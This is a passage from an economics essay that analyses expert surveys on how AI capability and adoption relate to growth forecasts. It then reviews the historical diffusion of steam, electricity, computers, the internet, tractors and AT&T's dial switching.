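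The calculation also squares the gap between the scenarios, which makes a small gap contribute even less. If the economists thought rapid progress would add 20 points, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by about 2.7 points. So despite the 0.3% figure, capability could still be important in a group that expected it to have much larger effects.

The figure is probably also too low for these economists. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. But the economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. Because the two scenarios are merged, disagreement over whether AI progress will be slow or moderate is counted as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI.

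Correcting for the merger would move roughly 1.5% of the total variance from disagreement about the economy to disagreement about capability. The range suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in the probability of slow progress, and median growth is 0.6 points lower in the slow scenario than in the moderate one, so the variance involved is (0.3 × 0.6)², or about 0.03 out of 2.2. After the correction, capability's share would be several times larger but still only about 2% of the total, compared with nearly 15% for disagreement within scenarios.

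Karger and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't depend on this calculation. They split the economists by whether the probability they gave the rapid scenario was above or below the median. The group above the median had slightly higher growth forecasts, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

The results are similar for AI experts and for other outcomes. In the next table, participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The figures are percentages of total variance, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

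| Forecast | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement within scenarios | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 84 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 80 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Economists, participation in 2050 | 60 | 40 | 0.2 |
| AI experts, growth in 2030 | 85 | 14 | 0.5 |
| AI experts, growth in 2050 | 68 | 31 | 0.4 |
| AI experts, participation in 2050 | 38 | 62 | 0.7 |

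The 2050 rows need more caution, since the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030.

### Disagreement about effects is broader than diffusion

The 16.1% covers every reason why two people might expect different growth in the same scenario, including some that have little to do with AI, so it does not measure only disagreement about how fast AI will spread. When economists explained why they expected only modest growth, they most often said that AI would spread unevenly and with long delays, as electricity and computers had. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and falling immigration. Some thought that shortages of power and chips would hold AI back.

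Suppose two economists agree exactly about AI, but one expects a trade war that would cut growth by half a point in every scenario. The decomposition counts this as disagreement within scenarios. About 10.5 of the 16.1 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenario, where ordinary disagreements about the economy probably matter most. The rapid scenario still produces far more disagreement relative to its low probability, so differing views about AI clearly account for some of the disagreement.

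Subtracting each forecaster's growth forecast for the slow scenario from their forecast for the rapid one would help show how much growth they think better AI would add. It would remove the effect of anything they expect in both scenarios, such as a trade war. But we still wouldn't know whether a small difference meant that they expect firms to be slow to use AI or that they expect its use to raise output only a little.

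### Forecasts of adoption

The survey question most relevant to diffusion is about the share of work hours in which Americans use AI. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 8.0% in the slow scenario and 24.2% in the rapid one, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024, so they evidently expect better AI to spread faster. But 24.2% is low for a world in which AI has overtaken people at most tasks, since Americans would still do about three quarters of their work without it. One reason may be that AI might reach that level only at the end of 2030, leaving firms little time to react.

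In the rapid scenario, the economists expect AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050, the AI experts expect 60%, and the superforecasters expect only 33%. All three groups had read the same description of AI in 2030, so the difference may well reflect different views about how AI would spread through the economy over the following twenty years or so.

Capability also matters more for forecasts of adoption than for forecasts of growth. The economists' forecast of adoption in 2030 is about 13.5 points higher in the rapid scenario than in a weighted average of the slow and moderate ones. Raising the rapid scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% would therefore raise expected adoption by about 1.8 points, or nearly a fifth of their overall forecast of 10.1%. The same change would raise expected growth by only about a twentieth. Karger and colleagues don't report a variance decomposition for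 adoption, but capability would probably account for a larger share of the variance than it does for growth.

The 2050 answers are harder to interpret because the question asks about hours that people work with help from AI. A bookkeeper's hours count as assisted if her accounting firm's AI agent helps her, but they drop out of the total if the agent replaces her. A firm staffed almost entirely by AI would therefore hardly affect the measure. A superforecaster who says 33% might expect firms to adopt AI slowly, or might expect AI to do a lot of work with no human involved.

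A different group of experts expects faster adoption. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters and the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its experts expected AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, as reported on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the panel's question. The public forecast 10% for 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's first results.

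The LEAP experts' 18% is about eight points above the economists' 10.1%. They also thought rapid progress was more likely, giving it a 23% chance on average, compared with the economists' 14%. But raising the economists' 14% to 23%, with their views about adoption unchanged, would increase their forecast by only about 1.2 points. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the LEAP experts expect firms to adopt the same AI faster. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians and the surveys took place at different times.

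### Weaknesses of the survey

Some problems with the survey make capability look less important than it is. Respondents may have read the scenarios differently, since each one bundles mental and physical skills. One person who assumes rapid progress may imagine AI that only just meets the description, while another imagines AI far beyond it. The decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about AI's effects, although it is about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because most written answers that departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. This somewhat eases the concern about the mix of skills, but it doesn't show how far beyond the description respondents imagined AI to be.

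The survey also covers the most extreme views poorly. It has no scenario faster than the rapid one, and Karger and colleagues capped the growth forecasts at 10% a year when they pooled them, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some of the AI experts had forecast much higher growth. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it removes much of the disagreement that Cunningham was trying to explain.

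The survey prominently displayed historical data while respondents answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to past growth rates. If this made their forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios too similar, the variance attributed to capability could be much too low. A true gap of three points instead of one would multiply that variance by nine. Disagreement within scenarios might also increase, so we can't tell how far the shares of variance would shift.

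Karger and colleagues also left some answers out of the decomposition because they were inconsistent. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a high probability and a very wide range of outcomes, but give a narrow range for growth overall. These answers could fit together only if the variance in the remaining scenarios were negative, which is impossible. The exclusions removed 11% to 21% of the economists' answers according to the main text, but roughly 6% to 16% according to an appendix. People who think rapid progress is both likely and very important are the most likely to give inconsistent answers, so dropping them may also have reduced the capability part.

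Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished the survey, and 121 remained after checks that they met the criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, which changed the growth forecasts only modestly. But people willing to spend a working day on questions about AI may also have unusual opinions about it, and weighting by experience and continent can't correct for that.

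These weaknesses are serious, and most of them bias the results in the same direction. Still, only a very large correction would make capability the main source of disagreement among these economists.

### Newer results from the expert panel

In February 2026, LEAP asked its members a shorter version of the same questions. The two surveys aren't fully independent, because some researchers worked on both, but LEAP's sample was larger and included 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the earlier survey, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. This is consistent with rapid progress adding only about one percentage point to growth, because raising its probability by 10 percentage points would then raise expected growth by only about 0.1 points.

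The computer scientists thought rapid AI progress was less likely than the economists did, giving it a median probability of 15%. But if it happened, their median forecast for growth in 2030 was 5.0%, compared with 3.0% for the economists. Their overall forecast was also higher, at 3.0%. It is hard to explain why the group that was more sceptical about rapid progress expected faster growth if the two groups disagree only about capability.

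Expectations about AI have continued to rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, and they don't show whether the panel reconsidered what AI can do or how widely people will use it, because the scale combines the two.

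The panel in the same survey may be underestimating capability. The median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. This is a reason to give the experts' capability forecasts less weight than their views on what would follow from a given level of capability, though one benchmark doesn't prove that they are wrong about AI in general.

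The experts are also very unsure about the longer term. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most panel members agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That makes any economic forecast for 2050 more uncertain.

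### How both conclusions could be right

Cunningham compared a different group of people than Karger and colleagues did. His collection includes forecasts of 18% and 30% growth, while most people in their survey expect close to 2.5%. The people in the survey disagree more about the effects of a given AI than about which AI will arrive, but this may not explain why an economist at a central bank disagrees with someone who expects explosive growth.

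However, the survey rules out a simple version of Cunningham's claim. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast would rise only to 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050, far below 18%. Cunningham can be right only if the people with the highest forecasts are thinking of AI well beyond the rapid scenario, and if economists would forecast similar growth rates when assuming the same AI.

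Korinek and Suh's model shows how that could happen. In their model, different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that still need people limit output. If agents did everything at the accounting firm except meet clients and sign tax returns, the firm could take on more clients only as fast as its partners could meet them and sign. If AI learned to do those last tasks too, the limit would disappear. In the model, wages collapse and growth takes off once automation passes a threshold of this kind. Two economists could accept this model and still give very different forecasts if only one of them expected AI to pass the threshold. Their disagreement would be about the AI, as Cunningham says.

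Epoch AI's model is harder to reconcile with his claim. In it, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The AI in the survey's rapid scenario could do far more than 30% of tasks, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.3%. Anyone who believes the model must disagree with that economist about how many of those tasks firms would give to AI, or about how much output would rise when they did.

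A future survey could separate these possibilities by adding a scenario in which AI and robots can do every job as cheaply and reliably as people. It could ask what share of all work, including work with no human involved, AI would be doing five and twenty years later, before asking about growth. If economists' growth forecasts were close to Korinek and Suh's, Cunningham would be largely right about the widest disagreements. If they still forecast growth of 3% or 4%, their answers about the share of work would show whether they expected slow adoption or small gains from using AI.

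## How fast steam, electricity, computers and the internet spread

Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to spread slowly because electricity and computers did. Both took decades to change how people work, but the number of decades depends on when we start counting, and on whether we count the places that use a technology or measure how much they use it.

### How economists measure adoption lags

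The broadest measurements come from the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors, who study records of how much each country used a technology, such as its tonnage of steamships or its number of personal computers. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found an average of 47 years and a median of 35. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) used a similar method for 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years.

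Some of the records start after a country had begun to use the technology, so Comin and his co-authors infer the adoption date from the shape of the usage curve. They assume that a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. Each new version helps a lot when a country has only a few and much less once it has many, so use grows fast at first and then slows. Leaving out an adjustment for income per person, their equation is

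ln(use) = level + ln(national income) + trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

The last term makes use grow by about c/(t − T) a year on top of the trend. If c is 1, telephone use grows about 20% a year faster than the trend five years after adoption, and about 5% faster after twenty years. So if a country's telephone use was growing 5% a year faster than the trend in 1920, the method dates its adoption to 1900. Comin and Hobijn estimate c and the trend from American data and assume both are the same everywhere. If one country always has twice as many telephones as another with the same income, their growth rates are still the same, so the extra telephones raise the "level" term without changing the estimated adoption date. This is how the method separates the adoption lag from intensity of use.

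Comin and Hobijn date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measure each country's lag from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, so the American lag is 25 years.

Some of the estimated adoption dates are later than a technology's first use. The method dates American adoption of electricity to 1902, twenty years after its invention. But Comin and Hobijn count the opening of a commercial power station in New York in 1882 as the invention, so Americans were using electricity from the start. The 1902 date means only that American electricity use later grew as though it had begun that year. The results also depend on the sample and the details of the method. The average lag for passenger railways is 101 years in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version and 73 in Comin and Mestieri's paper. In both papers, the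 economists discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

### Shorter lags but wider gaps in use

For each of four technologies, the table counts from the invention date in Comin and Hobijn and gives the year by which each share of the countries with usable estimates had adopted it. Steam and motor ships stand in for steam power.

| Technology | Invention | United States | First 10% of countries | Half | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
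|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 1813 | 1844 | 1903 | 1967 | 123 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1902 | 1907 | 1949 | 1956 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 1981 | 1983 | 1987 | 1990 | 7 |
| Internet | 1983 | 1988 | 1988 | 1991 | 1994 | 6 |

Across all 15 technologies, those invented ten years later reached countries after a lag that was 4.3 years shorter on average. Comin and Hobijn point out that this trend can't continue forever. The average lag for the internet was only 8 years, so if the trend were linear, the lag would have reached zero for technologies invented around 2002.

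The newest technologies probably also look faster than they were, because the data leave out countries that adopted them late. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they used only countries with more than ten yearly observations, which excludes any country that first recorded internet use after about 1993. The 99th percentile of the internet lags is 11 years, about the longest this rule allows. For personal computers, dated to 1973, the rule allows about 20 years and the 99th percentile is 19. The rule probably doesn't explain all of the trend towards shorter lags, because the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950. But we shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 49 years and 6.

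The gap between Western and other countries has narrowed in how soon they adopt a technology but widened in how intensively they use it. Comin and Mestieri fitted trends to both measures, counting Japan as Western. By those trends, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 to reach a typical country elsewhere, while one invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years. After allowing for differences in income, non-Western countries would eventually use the 1820 technology about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but the 1983 technology only about 24% as intensively. Individual technologies vary widely around these trends, but the direction was the same under every alternative method Comin and Mestieri tried.

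Countries partly catch up after they adopt a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gaps between countries in a typical technology closed by about 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result, which is about how far apart countries remain in the long run.

An average lag of 42 or 45 years is a bad forecast of how long American or European firms will take to use AI. It measures how long technologies took to reach countries, including many poor ones, and most countries can already get AI over the internet. For a rich country, the more useful evidence is how quickly use grew after a technology arrived.

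### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated steam's effect on British growth using growth accounting, which separates growth due to workers having more capital from growth due to getting more out of the same inputs. Crafts found that steam contributed little before 1830 and realised its potential only after 1850, when high-pressure steam arrived. Its effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

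Steam then gave way to electricity fairly quickly. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that steam's share of power in American manufacturing rose and fell within 50 to 60 years, and that by about 1899 factories were removing more steam power than they added.

For much of the century that British firms took to adopt steam, the engine they could buy was much worse than the one that eventually raised growth. A century therefore overstates how long they took to adopt a good engine.

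### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Electricity is the example economists use most often, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. By the late 1980s, computers were common in American offices but productivity was growing slowly, which puzzled many economists. David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, which were also visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric light had existed for two decades by 1899, but only 3% of American homes (8% in towns and cities) used it, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The shares for homes and factories each took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%.

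A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. According to History News Network's account of David's argument, owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

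Many factory owners first used electricity only to replace the engine. Jovanovic and Rousseau, drawing on Devine's 1983 history, describe textile firms that installed an electric motor to turn the old shafts, which still drove the looms and spinning machines. This was easy, but it left the factory organised around a single source of power.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order materials passed through the factory, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had to redesign their factories, and often build new ones, to benefit fully. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the sharp acceleration of productivity in American manufacturing after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and raised output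 per worker.

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the productivity gains slightly earlier, to the years after 1915, as separate motors and centralised power grids spread. That was at least 33 years after the New York power station opened. By 1929, nearly 70% of American homes had electricity, and adoption had levelled off in both homes and factories, though it later rose again in homes.

If we assume that everyone eventually adopts, we can convert these shares into the speed k of the logistic curve. Factories went from 5% to 50% in twenty years, which gives k = ln 19 / 20, or about 0.15 a year. At that speed, going from 10% to 90% would have taken about 30 years. For homes, the rise from 3% to 50% gives a k of about 0.17, or about 25 years from 10% to 90%. That curve would have put 85% of homes on the grid by 1929. The true figure was well below that, partly because rural areas were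 hard to reach. Electrification was therefore somewhat slower than the slow curve for accounting firms, which had a k of 0.2 and took 22 years.

### Computers and the internet

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of both the electricity and information technology eras to the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. In that industry, electricity reached 1% of factory horsepower in 1894, and computers and software reached 1% of the capital stock in 1971, the year Intel produced its first microprocessor.

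By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of capital in six of the 62 industries studied, but some industries made no substantial use of them until after 1985. Growth in the computer share kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after the start, and the share was still rising when the data ended. For electricity, the acceleration had ended by about 1905, only 11 years after the start.

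Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that information technology spread more slowly than electricity. But their figures for firms are hard to compare, because they measure computers as a share of capital and electricity as a share of power. A railway could have a computer in every office while computers made up only 1% of its capital, since track and trains cost so much more. Electric motors, meanwhile, could supply nearly all of a factory's power. Their comparison of households is fairer, because it uses the share of homes that had each technology. American homes took up the personal computer about as fast from 1971 as they had taken up electricity from 1894.

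That is surprising given how quickly computers improved. The quality-adjusted price of computers, relative to other consumer prices, fell by a factor of about 10,000 after 1960. Electricity and motor vehicles became cheaper by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that fast-falling prices may have given people a reason to wait, and that the main obstacle for households was probably learning to use a computer. Both explanations could apply to AI. An accounting firm that expects a much better agent next year may put off buying this year's, so faster progress in capability could delay adoption for a while.

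Productivity was also slow to rise. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

Computers may still have contributed to growth during those 25 years. The slowdown had begun more than a decade before the microprocessor, so something else must have started it, and the same cause may have hidden the gains from computers. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used growth accounting to compare information and communications technology (ICT) with steam and electricity, and found that ICT's contribution to American growth was already relatively large before 1995.

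The internet is harder to date separately from computers. Comin and Hobijn count from 1983, when computer networks introduced TCP/IP, a common set of rules for exchanging data. Half of the countries in their sample had adopted the internet by 1991. Its effect on productivity is hard to separate from that of computers, because growth accounting usually puts computers and communications equipment in one category, and the internet became popular just as American productivity growth was recovering.

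David was right that slow early growth doesn't show that a technology is unimportant. But many technologies that never become important also start slowly, so the comparison with the dynamo can't show that large gains are coming. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau used the comparison to argue that growth would be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. They rejected the view of the economist Robert Gordon, who had argued that information technology would not match electricity. For most of the two decades since, American productivity growth has been well below its rate in the 1950s and 1960s.

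### Why the start date matters so much

None of these technologies has an obvious start date, so the table shows how long each one took to reach a fixed point, counting from two different dates.

| Technology and end point | Time from an early start | Time from a later start |
|---|---|---|
| Steam: peak effect on British growth, about 1870 | About 100 years from Watt's patent (1769) | About 20 years from high-pressure steam (1850) |
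| Electricity: half of American factory power, about 1919 | 40 years from Edison's light bulb (1879) | 25 years from 1% of power in the median industry (1894) |
| Computers: end of accelerating adoption in American industry, about 1997 | 45 years from a mainframe's forecast of the presidential election (1952) | 26 years from the microprocessor (1971) |
| Internet: half of the countries in Comin and Hobijn's sample, 1991 | 22 years from the first link of ARPANET, its predecessor (1969) | 8 years from TCP/IP (1983) |

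The choice of start date can also change whether one technology looks faster than another. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule, adoption of electricity accelerated for 11 years and adoption of computers for 26. If electricity instead starts with the light bulb and computers with the microprocessor, the period is 26 years for both.

The choice of start date may also explain part of the trend towards shorter lags. Comin and Hobijn measure the lag for steamships from a patent, for cars from Daimler's first vehicle and for aviation from the Wright brothers' first flight, all very early versions of the technology. But they measure the lag for personal computers from the first machine built on a microprocessor, when large computers had been in use for over twenty years. If they had counted from 1952, the average lag for personal computers would have been 35 years instead of 14.

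If diffusion is measured from an early date, it includes the years spent improving the technology. A later start date, such as the arrival of the first version good enough for most users, attributes those years to a lack of capability instead. The choice of date therefore largely determines whether a delay is blamed on slow firms or on technology that wasn't ready, a question historians can examine only case by case.

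How long AI has been spreading also depends on the start date chosen. If it started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has been spreading for almost four years. If it starts with agents that can do most of a bookkeeper's work unsupervised, it may have started very recently or not at all. Patel would start counting only when AI can learn on the job.

### What these histories can tell us about AI

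These histories are most directly useful for checking forecasts. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI-assisted work to rise from 3.35% of American hours in 2024 to 40% in 2050, which implies a k of about 0.11 if the ceiling is 100%. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, they expected 62%, which implies a k of about 0.15. They therefore expected even this AI to spread, over the long run, about as fast as electric motors spread through American factories a century ago.

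That comparison has limits, since it sets work hours against horsepower and the survey's measure leaves out work that AI does alone. The economists also expect a faster start than electricity had. In the rapid scenario, their forecast of 24.2% for 2030 implies a k of about 0.37 in the first six years. But if AI took over most work within a few years, it would spread much faster than any of these general-purpose technologies did within a large economy.

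The histories offer very few independent examples. Only a few general-purpose technologies have good records, and computers and the internet overlap so much that they are almost one case. Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies include tractors, fertiliser and heart surgery, which are useful for measuring lags but did not reorganise most industries. Comin and his co-authors also chose major technologies with data for many countries, which leaves out those that failed to spread. In Comin and Hobijn, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries for only 18%, so knowing which earlier technology AI resembles narrows the range more than knowing that it is arriving in a rich country.

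AI also needs much less new equipment at the user's end. Electricity companies had to run wires to every home and factory, whereas an accounting firm can use an AI agent through the computers it already has. This removes one cause of the delay in electricity's spread, although AI still needs new data centres and the power to run them.

The most important difference is that, unlike the AI that Byrnes imagines, none of the earlier technologies could help install itself. If AI can do much of that work, it could spread much faster than they did. A factory owner in 1900 had to find an engineer who knew how to arrange machines around separate motors. The partners of an accounting firm might get a plan for reorganising their bookkeeping from the AI agent itself, though they, and perhaps their clients, would still have to agree to it.

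## Historical case studies of why adoption was slow

American farmers took about half a century to replace their horses with tractors. AT&T replaced its last local switchboard operators almost ninety years after the invention of a machine that could connect calls. People may have been slow to change how they worked, or the early machines may have been too poor or too expensive to be worth having. Economists have studied a few cases closely enough to partly separate these explanations.

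### Tractors

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors were the main reason for the fall, but most arrived after 1940. The delay is puzzling because, adjusted for inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. Sally Clarke estimated in 1991 that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't. Economists have blamed the delay on a lack of credit, uncertainty about crop prices, and the way Southern plantations organised their tenants.

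Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether farmers were slow to adopt tractors at all. They built a model with no barriers to adoption, in which farmers can rent a tractor for exactly as long as they need it and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land each year. They put the actual prices, wages and interest rates into the model and compared the predicted number of tractors with the number on farms from 1910 to 1960.

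Two changes made tractors more attractive to farmers than their purchase price alone suggests. First, tractors got better. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and technical details of almost every model made between 1919 and 1955 to estimate that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled, while its real price rose only modestly. Second, horses became more expensive to use as farm wages rose, because they needed more labour than tractors did. Wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

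When the model includes changes in both wages and tractor quality, it closely follows the actual spread of tractors, including the slow start. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. If quality stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. Farmers look slow to adopt only if we treat a tractor from 1910 as equal to one from 1960, and a farmer who kept his horses in 1925 may have made the right economic choice.

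Part of this close fit was built in. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the value of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity every year to match total output. They also smoothed prices over five years, which they say partly stands in for the cost of adjusting quickly. The real test is therefore the path between 1910 and 1960, which the model gets right for tractors but not for horses. Farmers gave up horses more slowly after 1940 than the model predicts, which looks like the kind of delay it leaves out.

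The most serious objection is that the model takes the improvement of tractors as given. If manufacturers learned what to improve from the farmers who bought their machines, cautious buyers in the 1920s may have delayed the better tractors of the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri acknowledge that they don't try to explain why quality rose so slowly. Their result is fairly convincing as an account of what farmers did with the tractors available to them.

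Early tractors could also do fewer jobs than later ones. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* found that they spread rapidly in the narrow range of uses that suited them, and more widely only after manufacturers made them more versatile. A national average for the 1920s therefore combines fast adoption in some kinds of farm work with almost none in others.

### Steam engines and the price of coal

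The tractor fits an older argument by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (1972) emphasised how much of an invention's improvement comes after the date historians assign to it. On this view, many people who seem slow to adopt an invention are waiting for a version that works well enough for them. But "well enough" can explain any delay after the fact, unless we can measure what the technology cost its users and what they would have gained from it.

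For steam engines, much of that cost was coal, and economic historians have long seen coal prices as critical to where people used them. Nuvolari, Verspagen and Von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700-1800. A Reappraisal*, fitted S-shaped curves to the number of engines installed in each county to compare how fast steam spread. They then examined how the number of engines related to coal prices, textile mills, blast furnaces and sites for water power, the main alternative to steam.

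Fuel was only part of an engine's cost, and engines that burned more coal could be cheaper to buy. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engines, introduced around 1800, had no condenser, the part that turns used steam back into water. Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* reports that this made them smaller and cheaper to install than James Watt's engines, but that they used about 25% more coal.

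Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Watt engine burns 400 tons of coal a year, and that a Trevithick engine costs £300 less but burns 500 tons. Where coal costs £0.25 a ton, the extra fuel costs £25 a year and cancels the £300 saving after twelve years. Where coal costs £1 a ton, it does so after three. The Trevithick engine could therefore be a sensible purchase beside a coalfield and a bad one fifty miles away, even if both buyers were equally well informed.

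However, a link between cheap coal and steam engines doesn't prove that fuel costs determined adoption. Counties with cheap coal usually had coal mines, and mine owners needed engines to pump out water. They would probably have bought more engines than other people even if coal had cost the same everywhere.

Engineers in Cornwall led the development of a high-pressure steam engine that saved a lot of fuel by letting the steam expand to get more work out of it. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) reports that people discussed this advantage widely from the start, so ignorance can't explain why the engine did not come into widespread use. Cheap coal may be part of the reason, since it made saving fuel less valuable. The case shows that a technically better machine isn't always adopted quickly, even when its advantage is well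 known.

### Telephone switching at AT&T

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and completed the conversion to dial on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978. Few companies have been better placed to automate. AT&T could raise money easily, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce.

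In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) investigated the delay using company archives and census records, and searched over 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when towns changed to dial. They argue that AT&T had built its whole business around the operator. A caller told her the name of an exchange and a number, and she plugged in a wire to make the connection. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had trouble.

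The machine only connected calls, so AT&T had to find other ways to do the operators' other work. It needed new telephones, new directories and sometimes new buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial. Exchanges had names but dials had only digits, so it also needed the idea of matching letters to digits. Replacing wages with capital costs changed the company's accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

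Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such links can block automation. Take switching and one activity that depends on it, such as billing. The cost of that activity per unit of service is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β × (1 if both are manual or both automated, otherwise 0)

where α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the benefit of having them work in the same way. The table gives the cost for two values of α, with β at 0.15.

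| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks manual | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only switching automated | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Both tasks automated | 0.65 | 0.45 |

When α is 0.2, automating only the switchboard raises running costs, even though the machine works. Changing everything lowers them, but the company must buy all the new equipment at once, which may cost more than it saves. When α is 0.4, automating the switchboard pays off by itself. In general, partial automation reduces running costs only if α/2 is greater than β. A good enough machine can therefore overcome an obstacle that looks purely organisational.

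Census records show that the switch to dial changed more than the operators' jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 towns and small cities that switched before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that hadn't. The switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and telephone employment by about 30%. The companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers than before, and the average manager supervised far fewer people. One supervisor had been able to watch a whole row of operators, but the remaining work was less uniform.

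This is good evidence that automation required reorganisation, but it doesn't show that reorganisation caused the delay. For much of the first thirty years, the machines weren't good enough for AT&T. In tests in the early 1900s, the company found that they neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators, who were by then fast and accurate. The machines didn't match operators on speed and errors until around 1917. AT&T then recommended them for large cities, and the first installation followed two years later. The company was adapting its business and improving the machines during the same years, so we can't say how much each contributed to the delay. The short gap after 1917 suggests that the quality of the machines mattered a great deal.

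Over the next sixty years, when a town adopted mechanical switching depended mostly on its size. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and about a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and machines saved far more in large cities than in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of those below that. Catalina, the last place to change, had about 2,000 residents.

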